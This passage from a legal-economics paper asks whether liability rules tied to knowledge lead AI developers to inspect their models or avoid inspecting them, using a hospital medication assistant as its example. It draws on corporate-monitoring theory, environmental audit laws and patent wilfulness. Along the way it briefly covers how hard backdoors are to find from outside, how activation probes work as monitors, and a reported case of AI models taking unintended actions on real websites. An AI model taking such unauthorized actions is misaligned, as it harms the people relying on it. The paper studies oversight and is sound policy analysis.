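Comparing neurons requires the weights of both versions. The developer has them, but a hospital that rents the model can only ask it questions and study its answers. A backdoor is especially hard to find that way, because the hospital would have to guess the trigger.

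Success in an auditing exercise doesn't guarantee success with a real model, because the exercise always contains something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find.

### What one flag tells its holder

Suppose the hospital's monitor is a probe that catches 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and that one order in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million orders, 100 are dangerous, and the probe flags 95 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe orders, which is 9,999. Therefore:

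chance that a flagged order is dangerous = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Only about one flag in 106 is correct, even though the probe seems very accurate. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the probe checks far more safe orders than unsafe ones.

A pharmacist who opens one of these flags learns that the risk to the patient is about 94 times higher than usual. That is a good reason to look at the chart, but she doesn't know that the patient is in danger, or even have the awareness of a high probability that the Model Penal Code accepts as knowledge of a fact. If each check takes two minutes, she will spend about three and a half hours for each dangerous order she finds. The harm a serious bleed does to a patient justifies that time, and a manager who understood these figures and told staff to ignore the flags might well be reckless.

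If the flags are independent, the chance that at least one in a queue of 300 is correct is about 94%. The hospital could therefore be fairly sure that somebody in the queue was in danger without knowing who.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on which orders the hospital checks with the probe. If the hospital checked only orders for patients taking warfarin, and one in 100 of those was dangerous, about 49% of the flags would be correct. A court therefore can't judge a flag from the probe's error rates alone. Basu and colleagues' real messages are a small-scale example. Hazards were quite common there, at 6%, but only three of the 21 messages that the model flagged in its own answers contained one.

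Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. Engineers often train a probe on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases, so its scores reflect a setting where half of all cases are dangerous. If the probe is well calibrated on that data, a score of 0.95 means the pattern is 19 times as common in dangerous orders as in safe ones. When only one order in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance that an order with that score is dangerous is 19 / (19 + 9,999), or about 0.2%. Anyone who relies on such scores in court, as the Raine family's complaint does, would need to show what the percentages meant.

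A second check can make a flag far more informative, but only if its mistakes differ from the probe's. The table uses the same million orders, with the second check applied only to those the probe flagged.

| Second check | Correct flags left | False flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 95%, but repeats half of the probe's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
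| Catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Catches 99% and wrongly flags 0.1%, with independent errors | 94 | 10 | 90% |

Another probe on the same activations would probably give results like the second row, since the two probes would tend to misclassify the same orders. A program that looks up the patient's drugs in a database of interactions uses different information, so its results could be closer to the last row. Neither check can catch the five dangerous orders that the first probe missed, and the second one misses a few more.

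When a flag comes from the last row, there is a 90% chance that the patient is in danger, which is much higher than for a flag from the first row. The look-up has to examine only about 10,000 orders in every million, and it reduces the flags the pharmacist has to read from 10,094 to about 104.

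## Does imputing knowledge make companies look or look away?

A company that checks its AI system for dangers prevents some injuries, but it also creates a record of every warning it received, which an injured patient's lawyer can demand. Supporters of aggregation say that companies will keep their information scattered unless courts combine it, but holding a company responsible for everything in its files also gives it a reason to keep fewer of them.

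### Why a company might prefer not to look

The economic version of this worry goes back to Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) illustrates it with a securities firm that could record its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. Recording lowers the firm's expected penalties by deterring some brokers, but raises them by producing evidence against the firm when other brokers commit fraud anyway.

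In their numerical example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the government detects one offence in five, so the firm expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the government detects half of the offences, so the firm expects to pay 1.5 penalties plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring therefore costs the firm more than not monitoring, and a larger penalty widens the difference.

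The firm in this example is liable whether or not its managers knew about the fraud. A rule that requires knowledge can make the problem worse, because an inspection may give the firm the knowledge a prosecutor has to prove. Diamantis points out that an internal audit can turn otherwise lawful conduct into a crime.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that reveal wrongdoing from measures that only make it harder or less rewarding. Linking the medication assistant to a database of drug interactions is mostly the second kind, because it prevents injuries without documenting earlier ones. Scanning the model's activations and saving the scores reveals failures. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has a clear reason to pay for the database, but has reasons both for and against running the scan.

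Their theory needs one adjustment for AI. Brokers may behave better because they think somebody is listening, but scanning a model helps patients mainly if engineers then repair it or warn its users.

### Ten bleeds or four

Suppose the assistant's developer can inspect its model for $2 million a year. Without an inspection, the assistant causes ten serious bleeds a year, each doing $1 million of harm. If the developer inspects, engineers repair some of the weaknesses and the number of bleeds falls to four. The total annual cost to everyone falls from $10 million to $6 million, including the $2 million for the inspection, so the developer ought to inspect.

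The developer's own costs depend on how many patients can prove their cases. Suppose 20% can do so without inspection records and 50% with them. The table gives the developer's expected annual cost under different rules.

| What the developer pays for each proven injury | Cost without inspection | Cost with inspection | Does it inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million, but only if it actually knew of the weakness | $0 | $8 million | No |
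| $3 million if it knew or could readily have found out | $6 million | $8 million | No |
| The same, but 40% of patients can prove their cases without its records | $12 million | $8 million | Yes |
| $3 million if it knew or could readily have found out, cut to $1 million if it inspected | $6 million | $4 million | Yes |
| $3 million if it failed to inspect, nothing if it inspected | $6 million | $2 million | Yes |
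| $1 million, whatever it knew | $2 million | $4 million | No |

If only actual knowledge counts, a developer that doesn't inspect pays nothing. One that does inspect expects to lose two of four cases, at $3 million each, and also pays for the inspection.

Constructive knowledge makes ignorance more expensive, but not enough to make inspecting worthwhile for the developer here. The developer expects to lose two cases either way, 20% of ten if it doesn't inspect and 50% of four if it does. Inspecting therefore adds $2 million to its costs, however large the awards are. Better proof would change the decision if it let enough patients win without the developer's records, for example because courts allowed patients' experts to test the model. At $3 million a case, the developer would inspect once the share of patients who could win this way passed about 27%.

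A reduced payment encourages companies to inspect only if not inspecting already costs them money. Under the actual-knowledge rule, the same discount would cut the cost of inspecting from $8 million to $4 million, but not inspecting would still cost nothing.

Under strict liability, in the last row, whether the developer is liable doesn't depend on what it knows. But inspection records can still help a patient prove that the assistant caused her bleeding, so the developer prefers not to have them. If every patient could prove the cause without those records, the developer would pay $10 million without an inspection and $6 million with one, so it would inspect.

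The figures are invented, and they leave out the customers a developer might win by showing hospitals good test results.

Discounts for self-reporting may need to be very large. If the government would otherwise catch one offence in five, self-reporting raises a company's chance of a penalty from 20% to nearly 100%, so it lowers the expected penalty only if the discount is more than about 80%. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the American sentencing guidelines offer too little, especially to large firms whose managers took part in the crime. Crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before, which is consistent with the guidelines doing little to encourage detection. Since 1999 the Justice Department has offered a stronger incentive by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that police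 themselves and cooperate.

### Polluters that audit themselves

In the 1990s, more than 20 American states tried to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with environmental law. Some granted a privilege, which limits the use of audit reports as evidence, some granted immunity from penalties for violations that a company found and disclosed, and many granted both.

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing facilities to see whether state environmental audit laws worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report that 78% of facilities audited themselves in states with such a law, 82% in states with a milder policy, and 80% in states with neither. The differences were not statistically significant. Disclosure of violations hardly varied either, at 28% or 29% in each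 group. Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which opposed the laws and paid for the survey but did not design it. Only 41% of the facilities approached took part, and they may have been unusually keen on audits.

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, instead compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003, adjusting for lasting differences between them and for nationwide trends. Privilege lowered emissions by about 8% to 16%, depending on the statistical model, while complete immunity raised them by about 5% to 12%. They argue that privilege encourages companies to audit, whereas complete immunity also removes much of their reason to prevent pollution. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), reports the same pattern.

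But they did not measure how many companies audited themselves. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, measured this for a sample of large listed companies and, like the survey, found that the laws had no significant effect on auditing. Facilities that audited were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, but privilege was associated with worse compliance. The studies measured different things, since a plant can break a reporting rule without emitting more, but together they leave the benefits of privilege in doubt. The case against complete immunity is somewhat stronger, although Khanna and Widyawati found that immunity did not significantly affect compliance.

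The threat of an outside inspection may matter more than legal protection. In the survey, 90% of facilities that audited said a very important reason for doing so was to find and correct violations before inspectors found them. In 1996 EPA wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and announcing that it would inspect mills the following year. Twelve of the mills disclosed violations. There was no comparison group, but the worked example also supports combining the threat of inspection with reduced penalties.

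Companies may also disclose mostly minor problems. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, a study of EPA's audit policy, cites earlier research in which more than 90% of disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their environmental performance. Those firms had volunteered, so the finding may not apply to companies that would rather not look for violations.

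The parallel with AI is closest where outsiders can check the same things the company can. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney, and a hospital can test how often a model misses drug interactions. If a danger shows up only in a rented model's activations, the developer has less reason to fear that somebody else will find it first.

### Engineers who don't read patents

Patent law provides a closer parallel, because knowing about a patent can increase the damages a company pays for infringing it. American courts can award up to triple damages for wilful infringement, and it is hard to accuse a company of wilfully infringing a patent it has never heard of. Lawyers have therefore long told engineers not to read patents. *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (Lemley and Tangri, 2003) discusses this problem and summarises a potential infringer's position as "ignorance is bliss,"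 in a passage quoted by Stanford Law School.

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette later surveyed researchers about the practice. In electronics and software, 37% said someone had told them not to read patents. Worries about wilful infringement were greater in those fields than in biotechnology and chemistry. This is good evidence that a knowledge-based penalty can lead companies to discourage looking, though the survey didn't measure how many researchers obeyed.

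The advice may also exaggerate the risk. Sandrik's *An Empirical Study*, using data from 2010 to 2020, found that reading patents does not by itself expose a company to higher damages. Similarly, Stoner and Miller write that EPA had rarely used companies' pollution audits against them, yet some facilities gave fear of this as a reason for not auditing. A rule that protects honest inspection may therefore achieve little if companies' lawyers don't trust it.

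A policy of ignorance can also backfire. In *Motiva Patents v. HTC* (2019), Judge Rodney Gilstrap let a claim of wilful infringement proceed because the plaintiff alleged that HTC had told its employees not to review other people's patents. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Willful Blindness* contrasts this with a case from the same year in which a court found no wilful blindness. *Enhancing Patent Damages* proposes going further, so that companies could face higher damages if they recklessly fail to search for patents. That would be a form of constructive knowledge, adjusted for how practical a search is in each industry.

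An AI developer has a stronger reason to examine its model than an engineer has to read patents. Engineers can often build a good product without reading any patents, but a developer has to test its model to make it work. Developers are probably most tempted to skip tests that would reveal a danger they could not easily repair.

### Evidence from AI companies

Some AI companies do investigate their systems and publish embarrassing results. Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. The possibility of liability did not prevent either disclosure. But published reports are a poor guide to how often lawyers discourage testing, because a company has no results to publish from a test it never ran.

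The Raine family's lawsuit shows how monitoring conversations can increase a company's legal exposure. If OpenAI had never scored Adam's messages, the family could not have cited the alleged scores, but he would have been no safer. They could still have argued that a careful company would have monitored such conversations, so a company's incentive to monitor depends heavily on its liability for failing to do so.

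A lack of records is harder to interpret, because a developer that deletes hospitals' inputs may be protecting patients' privacy, avoiding evidence, or both.

### What each remedy costs

Constructive knowledge requires a court to decide, after an injury, what an inspection would have found. Perrier argues that when a query is fast and takes few resources, declining to run it becomes a deliberate choice, which might support a finding of wilful blindness. But a company could then lower its score under Perrier's formula by making its records slower to search.

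A duty to inspect avoids this by penalising the failure to look. Its main drawback is that somebody has to specify the inspection. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a standard set too low produces too little checking, while an overly high one wastes money. Courts also find it easier to verify that a company installed a technology than to judge how diligently its staff used it. A developer could run every required scan and still give little attention to the results. If inspecting also removed all liability, the developer would pay nothing for the four remaining bleeds and might sell the assistant too widely.

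Protecting good-faith testing can deprive patients of evidence or weaken the developer's reason to make repairs. EPA's 1995 policy offers limited protection. A company that promptly discloses and corrects a violation it found can avoid the part of the penalty that exceeds its economic gain from the violation, but EPA may still recover that gain if it is significant. The policy excludes repeat violations and those causing serious harm. An AI version could remove punitive damages if the developer promptly repaired a weakness found in testing or warned its customers about it, while patients kept their right to compensation and to see the records. The exclusion for serious harm would make little sense for a medication assistant, because the testing is meant to prevent serious harm.

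Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide who knew what, or which scans a reasonable developer would have run. Strict liability also encourages prevention, because the developer knows its product better than a judge does. Its main drawback is that it can still discourage inspection when the results would help patients prove their cases. The Law Commission's proposed presumption of a defect could reduce that problem, because some patients could then win without the developer's records.

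Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine strict liability with a duty to inspect. Every company pays for the harm it causes, but one that fails to inspect pays more. For a company that has done its duty, they set the payment like this:

payment = harm / probability of detection

In the worked example, half of the injured patients can prove their cases after an inspection, so the developer would pay $2 million for each proven injury. Its expected cost, including the inspection, would be $6 million, which is what the bleeds and the inspection cost society. Inspecting would be the cheaper choice only if a developer that did not inspect had to pay more than $3 million per proven injury. At $5 million per proven injury, that developer would expect to pay $10 million, the full cost of the harm. To set these amounts, a court or regulator would have to estimate how many injured patients never find out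 why they bled.
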